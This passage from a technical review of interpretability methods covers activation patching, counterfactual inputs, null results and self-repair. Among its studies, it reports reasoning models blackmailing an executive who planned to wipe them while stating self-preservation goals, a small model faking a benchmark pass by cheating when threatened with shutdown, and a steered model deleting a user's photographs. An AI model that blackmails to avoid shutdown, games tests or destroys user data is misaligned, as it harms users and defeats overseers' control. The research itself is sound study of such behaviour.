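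For IOI, the circuit track uses the ABC prompt, so a good score means that a method found the components that respond to the difference between a repeated name and three unrelated names. The counterfactual used in the search also affects the score. In GPT-2 small, a fast approximation to patching found circuits with an average distance from the full model's behaviour of 0.03 when it used counterfactual activations and 0.29 when it used mean activations, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual activations to do better because the benchmark also uses them to score the circuits.

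Even with one type of counterfactual, a connection's estimated effect can vary between prompts. One team in the shared task found that some connections had positive effects on some prompts and negative effects on others from the same task. The team resampled the training data and kept only connections whose effect had a consistent sign, and its circuits were among the closest to the full models. Pairing each prompt with a fixed counterfactual makes the teams' entries comparable, but it doesn't test whether a circuit would work as well with a different pairing.

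### Noise instead of a second text

Early studies often corrupted a prompt instead of writing a second one. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject (the vectors that enter the first layer), then restored activations to see which ones brought back the correct fact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this method with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

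Their factual test used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL. They restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which fits the earlier claim that MLPs in the early and middle layers recall facts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

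In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the choice of which word to corrupt mattered at least as much as the method of corrupting it. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, using either noise or token replacement, and restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With the logit difference as the outcome, noise detected one of the two Duplicate Token heads and token replacement detected neither. With the probability of the correct name as the outcome, token replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads and noise detected two. Both methods missed at least two of the three Name Movers on both outcomes. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first two names, almost every version of the experiment detected all three Name Movers.

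Zhang and Nanda measured the attention of the Name Movers to test whether noise pushes the model off distribution, into conditions unlike those of ordinary text. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The split alone is weak evidence that the model is off distribution, because an ordinary sentence with no repeated name also provides no basis for favoring either of the first two names.

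A second test is harder to explain that way. Patching in the original outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, which influence where the Name Movers attend, restored the logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). After noise, the same patch recovered only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention stayed abnormal. Noise had apparently damaged something else that the Name Movers depend on. It also made L0H10, a Duplicate Token head that reads the noised embeddings almost directly, appear harmful on some measures, although this head normally helps.

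Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement wherever a suitable counterpart exists. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, applying it to a sequence of tokens that makes a model switch from English to French. Such a trigger may have no natural counterpart to replace it with.

### Edits to a model's own reasoning

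Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and experimenters can edit this text too. But the text is the model's own output, so experimenters may insert a sentence that the model would never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

In one experiment, researchers gave four reasoning models the role of a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe the assistant and is having an affair. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, they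 had the model write many continuations from the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning, as judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings.

Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The pattern was similar when Macar and colleagues chose the insertion points at random instead of choosing the most influential sentences. They also classified what happened in the text immediately after each insertion:

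| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences. For example, after the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model went on discussing who held the keycard to the server room. But the share of insertions that changed the plan was nearly the same for all four sources, so the ignored sentences cannot explain the whole gap in blackmail rates. The classification covered only 128 characters on each side of the insertion, so it could miss a model returning to its original plan later. The shares differed more in a similar scenario about whistleblowing, where resampled sentences changed the plan in 87.4% of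 cases, compared with 70.5% to 78.5% for the other three sources.

The reason resampled sentences work better is less clear. A transformer receives only tokens, so an identical sentence at the same point has the same effect whoever wrote it, and the advantage must come from the wording. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", casts doubt directly on the plan in the sentence before it, while a general statement of doubt could refer to anything. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled ones, so choosing probable words was apparently not enough.

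The result also depends on the domain. In mathematics problems, the models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of handwritten ones. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that inserted text had large effects on a robot controlled by a model that writes out its reasoning. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting reasoning that named the right one recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, inserting reasoning that named the wrong object lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. An object's name gives the controller something specific to act on, while a general expression of doubt does not.

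### Removed sentences that come back

Deleting a sentence has a different problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues first measured a sentence's importance without correcting for this. They generated 100 continuations from the point just before the sentence and kept those that began with a dissimilar sentence. They then compared the distribution of outcomes with the original one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By this measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important.

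They then counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed away, and called this number the sentence's resilience. After each round, they looked for the new sentence most similar to the removed one. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, they resampled again from that sentence. Their corrected measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which no similar sentence appears anywhere:

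importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( outcomes when nothing similar to Sᵢ appears from position i onward ‖ outcomes with Sᵢ present ).

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalisations than causes, but add that a model could have a disposition towards self-preservation that doesn't appear in its text.

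The correction introduces a selection effect. It keeps only continuations in which an idea never returns, so it selects them by what happened after the intervention. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the first deleted sentence had. The high importance of planning sentences may therefore partly result from this selection. This objection is weaker for self-preservation, because the selected continuations ended in much the same way as the originals.

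Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning between prompts, much as activation patching moves activations between runs. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the first few sentences of each chain after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small steps, so deleting it from the prompt did not remove its effect from the reasoning.

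Another experiment used ordinary input replacement, changing only the candidate's name on a résumé to suggest either a Black woman or a white man. Averaged over eight résumés, differences in the kinds of sentences in the model's reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the name's total effect on the decision to offer an interview. That figure comes from a regression, so some other factor could have influenced both the sentences and the decision.

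### Whether real text is always on distribution

Input replacement avoids the mixed states that a patch can create, because the whole run is computed from a single input. But that input can still be a text that the model would almost never receive. Whether a counterfactual is on distribution depends on the edit and on which distribution the experimenter has in mind, which could be web text, the prompts of one task, or the model's own outputs.

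Who wrote the replacement text matters most for models trained to act as assistants. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five such models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was more certain about the next token when it read its own answers. The gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, so experiments on small models may miss it. When another model's replies replaced a model's own in a conversation with the same format, the model also encoded its uncertainty along a direction almost unrelated to the one it used for its own replies. A fluent and relevant replacement reply can therefore still change the model's internal state.

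Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models sometimes recognise text inserted into their own replies, and often return to their usual answer without remarking on it. An edit may therefore have a small effect because the model rejected it, even if the edited content was relevant.

Experimenters can check a counterfactual text before relying on it. One check is its likelihood under the model. For n tokens, the average surprisal is

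−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens).

If the original word had a probability of 0.2 and its replacement has one of 0.001, the surprisal at that word rises from 1.6 to 6.9 nats. The words that follow also need checking, because an odd replacement can make an ordinary continuation surprising. An unlikely edit can still be valid, and the experiment with the AI agent shows that an edit made with attention to likelihood may still not work like the model's own text. Comparing surprisal before and after the edit is most useful for finding unintended differences in plausibility.

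The model should also answer the counterfactual prompt correctly. In MIB's colour questions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 100% with the usual answer labels A to D and 52% with random letters such as E, Z, F and L. A run in which the model picks the wrong letter is a poor source of activations representing the correct answer. When testing for specific variables, Mueller and colleagues discard pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong. This makes the source runs more reliable but limits the conclusions to prompts the model answers correctly.

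Using several wordings reduces the risk that a result depends on one phrase. MIB writes each sum in six ways, from "What is 27 plus 64?" to bare numerals. Wang and colleagues asked each question in seven ways and kept only the questions on which the model's preference stayed the same. They also gave each inserted passage alone to a separate model and dropped the passage if that model could not identify which answer the passage favoured. This second check confirms that the text expresses the intended content, but not that the model under study represents it the same way.

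Finally, an experimenter can make an edit that leaves the target variable unchanged. Replacing "king" with "duke" changes the word and its associations but not the gender. If "duke" shifts the pronoun as much as "queen" does, gender is a poor explanation of the shift. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by inserting passages that argued for the answer a model already preferred. All eight models departed from the inserted position far more often when it contradicted their preference, so the content of the passage caused much of their resistance, not just the fact that the model hadn't written it.

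## Null results and whether the intervention changed its target

Suppose an experimenter copies the "queen" vector into the "king" run and the logit difference between "he" and "she" stays at 3. This may mean that the model doesn't use gender to choose the pronoun, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a failed patch does not prove a variable irrelevant. At least five explanations fit the result, and testing each one requires a different observation.

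| Explanation | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| The code never applied the edit | The value recorded at the site is still the original one |
| The edit left the target variable unchanged | The site's value changed, but an independent readout still gives the original gender |
| Later layers offset the change (self-repair) | The readout changed, and later components then shifted the output back |
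| The outcome measure was too coarse or the sample too small | An edit with a known effect also fails to register, or the confidence interval includes effects that matter |
| The network does not use the variable | All the other explanations fail, and the interval around zero is narrow |

An experimenter can reach the last explanation only by ruling out the others, and it then covers only the sites and prompts tested. For example, noising one branch of the OR network gives a null even though the network uses that branch. Kadu and colleagues measured how weakly single-site patches can test for an interaction in trained models. They recorded 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, and used the connection between two sites to work out which interaction these patches were likely to miss. In 171 of the runs, this interaction was over ten times larger in mean square when they patched both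 sites together than when they patched single sites. A null from single-site patches is therefore weak evidence against a variable that works through two sites jointly.

### Target engagement

Drug developers have the same problem when a trial finds no benefit. The drug may not have reached the tissue, it may have bound too little of its receptor, or the receptor may not matter to the disease. In an analysis of Phase II decisions for 44 drug programmes at Pfizer, it was impossible to tell in 43% of cases whether the mechanism had been adequately tested.

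Target engagement is the term for a drug's interaction with its intended target. *PET in the characterization of immune diseases and development of therapeutics* says that developers have to show enough of it to make the desired effect plausible. In the brain, they often measure it by positron emission tomography (PET), with a radioactive tracer that competes with the drug for the same receptors. *PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* gives the formula

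occupancy = (BP at baseline − BP on the drug) / BP at baseline × 100%,

where BP is the tracer's binding potential. A fall from 2.0 to 0.2 would mean that the drug occupies 90% of the receptors.

Aprepitant, which blocks the brain's NK1 receptors, shows how this measurement affects the interpretation of a null result. *The Significance of NK1 Receptor Ligands* reports that sufficient doses occupied more than 90% of these receptors in the striatum. Yet according to *Experimental medication treatment approaches for depression*, the drug failed to beat placebo in five depression trials. With occupancy that high, the dose was probably not too low, although some researchers later argued that drugs of this type need close to 100%. The required occupancy may be only 5–10% for a drug that activates its receptors, but 90–95% for one that blocks them.

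*Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* proposes a decision rule for early stroke trials. A drug that fails to engage its target should not go on to a large trial. If a drug engages its target but nothing improves, researchers should reconsider whether the mechanism matters.

Psychologists use a manipulation check for the same purpose. For example, a researcher studying how mood affects memory might show participants a sad film and ask them how they feel. If the film did not make them sad, the researcher cannot conclude from unchanged memory scores that sadness has no effect on memory. Asking people about their mood can change it, but an experimenter can record a network's activations without affecting the run.

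### Checking the edit before the output

The simplest check is a no-op patch, which overwrites a site with the value it already has. The output must stay the same, apart from rounding. Any other change would mean the code has a fault, such as a patch that also rescales the vector. But code that never applies a patch also passes this check, so the check needs a companion test in which something must change.

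*THEIA* (2026) combines counterfactual input replacement with activation patching in a modular network for a logic with the values true, false and unknown. The inputs in each of 4,719 pairs differed only in the part that one module reads, so the other module's output had to be identical within each pair, and it was. Copying the first module's output from one run into the other then changed the prediction from true to unknown in every pair. Such clean pairs were possible because the network is modular, whereas in a language model a one-word edit can affect every later position.

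The next step is to record how much the site actually changed. For a complete patch, the recorded vector should equal the donor's. For a partial edit, the realised fraction is

f = (h_edited − h_original) · (h_donor − h_original) / ‖h_donor − h_original‖².

An experimenter can measure how far an edit moved an activation towards the donor activation, as a fraction of the distance between the original and donor activations. This fraction is 0 if the edit made no progress towards the donor and 1 if it covered the whole distance in that direction. An experimenter who adds a vector instead of copying one can compare the vector's length with the size of the natural difference between the runs' activations.

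*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared several edits with a reference edit, which copied activations from a run with the correct task prompt into every later layer of a run with a shuffled prompt. Copying the target activation at only one layer had almost no effect by comparison. Adding a steering vector on the scale of the change that the model makes by itself also did almost nothing, while the much larger vector that researchers conventionally use changed the answers in both models. The one-layer patch set the site to exactly its target value, so an undersized edit cannot explain its null result. Other positions or later layers may have supplied the old information again. Increasing the size of the steering vector until the answer changes does not settle how to interpret the null results, because the large vector no longer reproduces the model's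 own change.

After confirming the size of the edit, the experimenter needs to measure the target variable, usually with a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict a property from activations. This probe has to be different from any used to build the edit, because subtracting a linear probe's direction from a vector necessarily lowers that probe's score, even if the direction has nothing to do with the property.

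A positive control is an edit that must change the output if the method works. Replacing the final position's residual stream after the last layer is a good choice, because this vector alone determines the next-token probabilities. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) used this control to locate a fault in a measurement. It scored a model's "Yes" and "No" logits on the question of whether a value exceeded a threshold. These scores did not follow the mathematically expected distribution, yet replacing the final hidden state reproduced the source run's output. The intervention therefore worked and the yes/no question was a poor measure, so later tests used the probabilities of continuations directly.

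The two unpatched runs also have to differ. An example audit in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes confirming that the counterfactual input measurably shifts behaviour and recording both baselines before patching. Many papers report the share of the gap that a patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual).

If the gap is 0.1 logits, a numerical error of 0.05 appears as a 50% recovery. For one task, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* excluded pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256.

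### How small an effect the test could have missed

An outcome measure can miss an effect however large the sample. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from sham runs, in which nothing had been changed. Its stated confidence did distinguish them to some extent, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.647. Confidence therefore ranked a random altered run and a random sham run correctly 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

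The number of trials also limits what a null result can rule out. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports that restoring activations failed in all 13 held-out cases. If the true success rate is p, the probability of 13 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹³. This probability equals 0.05 when p is 20.6%, so the data are still compatible with a success rate of one in five. The common approximation 3/n puts this upper bound at 23%. With 120 failures and no successes, the exact bound would be 2.5%.

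An equivalence test can show that an effect lies within a margin chosen beforehand, whereas a non-significant difference alone does not limit how large the effect could be. In one comparison of 167 pairs, *Knowledge After Collapse* established equivalence within 10 percentage points but not within 7.5. Ferrara used 11,216 paired trials to bound the models' AUROC for detecting an alteration at less than 0.15 percentage points above chance.

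### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn the readout of the target variable into a score. They tested BERT, an early language model, on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The target variable was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The other property, which an edit should leave unchanged, was the grammatical number of "keys", the noun just before the blank.

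The study trained the validation probes on 40% of the sentences and the probes used to build the edits on a different 40%, and kept the rest for testing. It also balanced the validation data so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. Otherwise, a probe for "boy" could partly rely on information about "keys". Before any edit, the validation probes in the last layer identified the two properties with 99.4% and 88.4% accuracy.

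Let P̂ be the validation probe's distribution after the edit and P* the intended distribution. The distance TV, for total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a counterfactual edit, such as singular to plural,

completeness = 1 − TV(P̂, P*).

If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.85 after the edit, completeness is 0.85. Some edits instead try to remove the information, in which case P* gives all k possible values the same probability:

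completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × TV(P̂, P*).

A result of 0.85 to 0.15 is 0.35 away from an even split, so the removal's completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30.

Selectivity compares the probe's distribution for another property before the edit (P) and after it (P̂):

selectivity = 1 − TV(P̂, P) / m,

where m is the largest change possible from P. If the probabilities for "keys" go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, TV is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67.

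Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S). A completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give a reliability of about 0.64. If the probe was certain of the original value, an intervention that does nothing has a completeness of 0 and a selectivity of 1. Its reliability is 0, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.5.

| Method in BERT's last layer | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
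|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These scores are from each method's most reliable setting. Stronger settings generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, so a method that passes the check in one layer may fail it in another.

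Completeness and selectivity are more useful for interpreting a null result than their mean, reliability. If completeness is low, the target variable may not have changed. Low selectivity is mainly a problem for positive results, though a side effect can also cancel a real effect and produce a null. FGSM and INLP have fairly similar reliability, but a null after FGSM would be much stronger evidence that changing the subject's number has no effect.

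The scores also depend on the validation probes. AlterRep's completeness is 1.00 and INLP's is 0.33, although both methods use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may handle removal badly because every English subject has grammatical number, so their training data included no vector without it. The nonlinear methods have a different weakness because they adjust the vector until a probe misclassifies it, and a second probe trained on similar data might make the same mistake.

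### Information that the network does not read

A validation probe can detect a change in information that the network never uses. Suppose two numbers in the stream, x₁ and x₂, are both +1 for a female subject and −1 for a male one. The later layers use only x₁ to choose the pronoun. Because x₁ and x₂ always agree on real text, a probe with the score 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ classifies every example correctly.

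An edit that changes only x₂ from −1 to +1 raises this score from −1 to 0.6, so the probe now predicts a female subject. The pronoun stays the same, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network does not use gender. A second probe trained on other real texts could be wrong in the same way.

Applying the probe at a later layer helps only a little, because an edit can remain in the residual stream even if no component uses it. Finding the edited information at another token position is better evidence, because attention must have carried it there, but this still doesn't show that the information reached the components that determine the answer.

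Canby and colleagues provide some evidence that their probes track information BERT uses. BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time without an edit, and more complete edits generally lowered its accuracy further. This test used the last layer, whose output goes directly into the prediction, so it cannot show how well the probes track the information the network uses in earlier layers. A probe can also miss a change to the variable if the edit produces a format that the probe cannot decode.

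### A suppressed cheating direction

In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had failed a coding benchmark seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could cheat by setting a variable that faked a pass. The researcher trained a probe to predict cheating from activations during the response, then subtracted the probe's direction from every token's residual stream at layer 20. Averaged across three conditions, the cheating rate did not change according to one AI judge and fell by about 9 percentage points according to another. Most of that 9-point fall came from a 30-point fall in one condition.

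The code did apply the edit, since both judges found that suppression made the model more likely to describe the cheat as using existing infrastructure. In a positive control, adding a direction derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions changed the cheating rate by 14 to 52 points in seven of nine conditions. The outcome measure could therefore detect large changes, but the control added a vector at a different layer, so it did not test whether subtraction at layer 20 works.

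Smaller effects remain possible because, with 30 to 50 responses per group, each comparison was uncertain by about 20 to 25 points either way. The judges also disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one condition, one judge classified 80% of the unedited responses as cheating and another classified 33%.

The most serious doubt is whether the edit changed the target variable. Other probes, trained on the last token of the prompt, predicted cheating well within the conditions they had seen, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, but scored only 0.49 to 0.52 on a condition left out of training. They had apparently learned to recognise the conditions, which had different rates of cheating. The suppressed direction came from a probe on the response, so it may not have the same fault. Still, only a readout that works across conditions could show that the edit removed a representation of cheating.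 The null result rules out that the edit never ran and that suppressing this direction has a large, consistent effect. It remains possible that the edit didn't change the target variable, that later layers compensated for the change, or that the network doesn't use the variable.

### Injected pain that models did not report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a null result with better controls. Ferrara added a "pain direction", derived from descriptions of pain, to the residual stream while Llama and Qwen models read and answered neutral tasks. In a new turn, without adding the vector to that turn's tokens, Ferrara asked the models whether anything had changed and offered pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing as answers. The direction also altered the models' first answers, so a text-only condition measured what they could infer from the text of those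 answers alone.

The 7B and 8B models almost never named the injected state. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose, none of the 120 trials had a correct report that the text-only condition lacked, which puts an upper bound of 2.5% on the share of such trials in each of these combinations. The edit clearly ran, because it changed 79% to 100% of the models' task answers.

A trained adapter, a small set of extra weights, served as a positive control for the report. After the adapter was trained on 80 tasks, the model with the adapter named the correct condition on all 40 held-out tasks, although the visible text was the same in every condition, so the report format could carry the information. The model correctly named directions absent from the adapter's training at most 6% of the time, so the adapter had mainly learned labels for particular edits.

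The injected signal also reached the tokens where the model formed its report. A probe on those tokens separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The tokens had received no added vector, so attention must have carried the signal to them. A five-way probe still identified the condition in the last layer with 99.5% accuracy in Llama and 84.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. So complete erasure by later layers cannot explain the null result, although those layers could still have stopped the signal from affecting the answer.

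It is less certain whether the signal represented pain. Ferrara trained the probe on the injected conditions themselves, so it could succeed by recognising any difference between the added vectors. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. At about the usual dose, 9 of the 10 completions under the pain direction contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". The direction still had distinctive effects on behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

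If the edit produced a state closer to self-reproach than to pain, that could explain the lack of pain reports, but not why the models also rarely reported any change. The experiment shows that the edit ran, that the report format could convey the signal, and that any effect on the reports was small. It doesn't show whether the edit produced pain in particular, or whether the models never use the signal for self-report or later layers suppress it.

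### A prefix that failed its manipulation check

Changes to the input need the same checks. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents in a residential facility where an authority became increasingly coercive. In some groups, every agent received a prompt prefix of about 200 tokens instructing it to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The outcome measure was an index of "collective pathology", which rose with private monologue and sexual content and fell with protective speech.

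In Llama 3.3 70B, the prefix lowered the index in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui then tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, and the increase in Japanese did not recur. The study's manipulation check required the amount of protective vocabulary with the prefix to be more than 1.2 times the amount without it. Both models passed this check in a pilot with three runs per condition, but failed it in both languages in the main experiment, which had ten.

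| Model | Ratio, Japanese | Ratio, English | Effect on index, Japanese | Effect on index, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.63 | 2.41 | +0.77 | −1.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.21 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 | −0.14 | −0.62 |

For GPT-4o-mini in English, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −2.38 to −0.45 standard deviations, so the prefix probably changed something even though the ratio was exactly 1.00. There is no such evidence for the two Japanese nulls. Fukui favours the explanation that the models responded to the prefix differently from Llama, but acknowledges that the prefix may not have influenced them at all.

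The Japanese intervals extend to +0.37 for GPT-4o-mini and +0.68 for Qwen. They exclude an increase as large as Llama's estimated +0.77 but are compatible with a smaller one. They do not show why the increase was absent. The models may have ignored the prefix, followed it without using more protective words, or followed it in ways whose effects on the index cancelled out.

The check was also weak. It counted words from a fixed list, so it could miss protective speech that used different words, and protective speech was already part of the outcome index. A separate test could have each agent restate its instructions or choose between a protective and a harmful act in an unrelated scenario. If the prefix changed those responses in Japanese, that would rule out the models ignoring the prefix as the explanation for the null result.

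## When later layers offset the intervention

A patch can change its target variable and still leave the output almost unchanged, because later components contribute differently in the patched run. To detect this self-repair, an experimenter has to measure both a component's direct contribution to the answer and how much worse the answer gets when the component is removed.

### Direct loss and observed loss

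Because the residual stream is a sum, a token's logit is approximately a sum too, with one term per component. A component's term is its direct effect. It is the dot product of the component's output with the vector that the network uses to score that token, at the normalisation scale of the unedited run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

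In a hypothetical case, an attention head directly adds 2.0 logits to the right answer. An experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which has a direct effect of about zero. The direct loss is therefore about 2.0 logits, but the answer's logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is the difference, about 1.5 logits, so everything after the head offset about three quarters of the direct loss.

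The 1.5-logit gap is a net figure. Later components may also have used information from the head to raise the same answer's logit. If losing that information lowered the logit by another 0.4, the compensation must have been 1.9. Compensation can therefore be present even when the gap is zero. When the logit falls by more than the direct effect, Rushing and Nanda call the result downstream breakage.

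### Two rocks and one bottle

Removing a component can also have no effect because of overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes were active all along. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Other examples are the OR network and two neurons that can each drive a third close to its maximum.

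Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* classes backup heads as an example.

Removing one component has no measured effect under either overdetermination or self-repair. Under overdetermination, the second component was already active and its output stays the same, whereas under self-repair its output changes to compensate for the removal. To distinguish the two, an experimenter can remove the first component while freezing the second at its output from the unedited run. Freezing makes no difference under overdetermination, but under self-repair it reveals the effect of the removal.

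According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Parallel causes in networks usually add up, so removing either one has some measurable effect. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small are possible examples, but noising and denoising alone don't show whether the second head's output stayed the same.

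### From backup heads to erasure neurons

Kevin Wang and colleagues observed self-repair in the Backup Name Movers of the IOI circuit in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that ablating a whole attention layer made another layer compensate, and that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, so the models did not learn to compensate from having units randomly disabled during training.

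Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Later components sometimes offset almost none of the loss and sometimes more than all of it, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean mechanism, and they identified two contributors to it.

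The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length before the network computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number S′ and amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

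Suppose that the original logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% increase in scale has offset more than half of the direct loss, although no other component has changed its output. In Rushing and Nanda's measurements, this effect was roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. It also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its greatest direct effect, S/S′ exceeded 1 for 91% under resampling and for all of them under zero ablation.

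The second contributor is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to an answer's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

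### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation and that the method of measuring it hid the pattern. For each prompt, an ablation tests a component at only one value, and the experimenter does not choose how that value varies between prompts.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. They measured the mean logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect of changing the statement.

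Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on the statement that the model reads, and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Overwriting the activation with any value v then delivers the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The original value has a dose of +1, the partner's value −1 and the midpoint 0. Two hypothetical pairs of activations, (4, 1) and (4, 3), show how unequal the doses from one procedure can be:

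| Value written into the neuron | Dose for (4, 1) | Dose for (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The original value | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The mean of all four activations, 3 | +0.33 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.67 | −7 |

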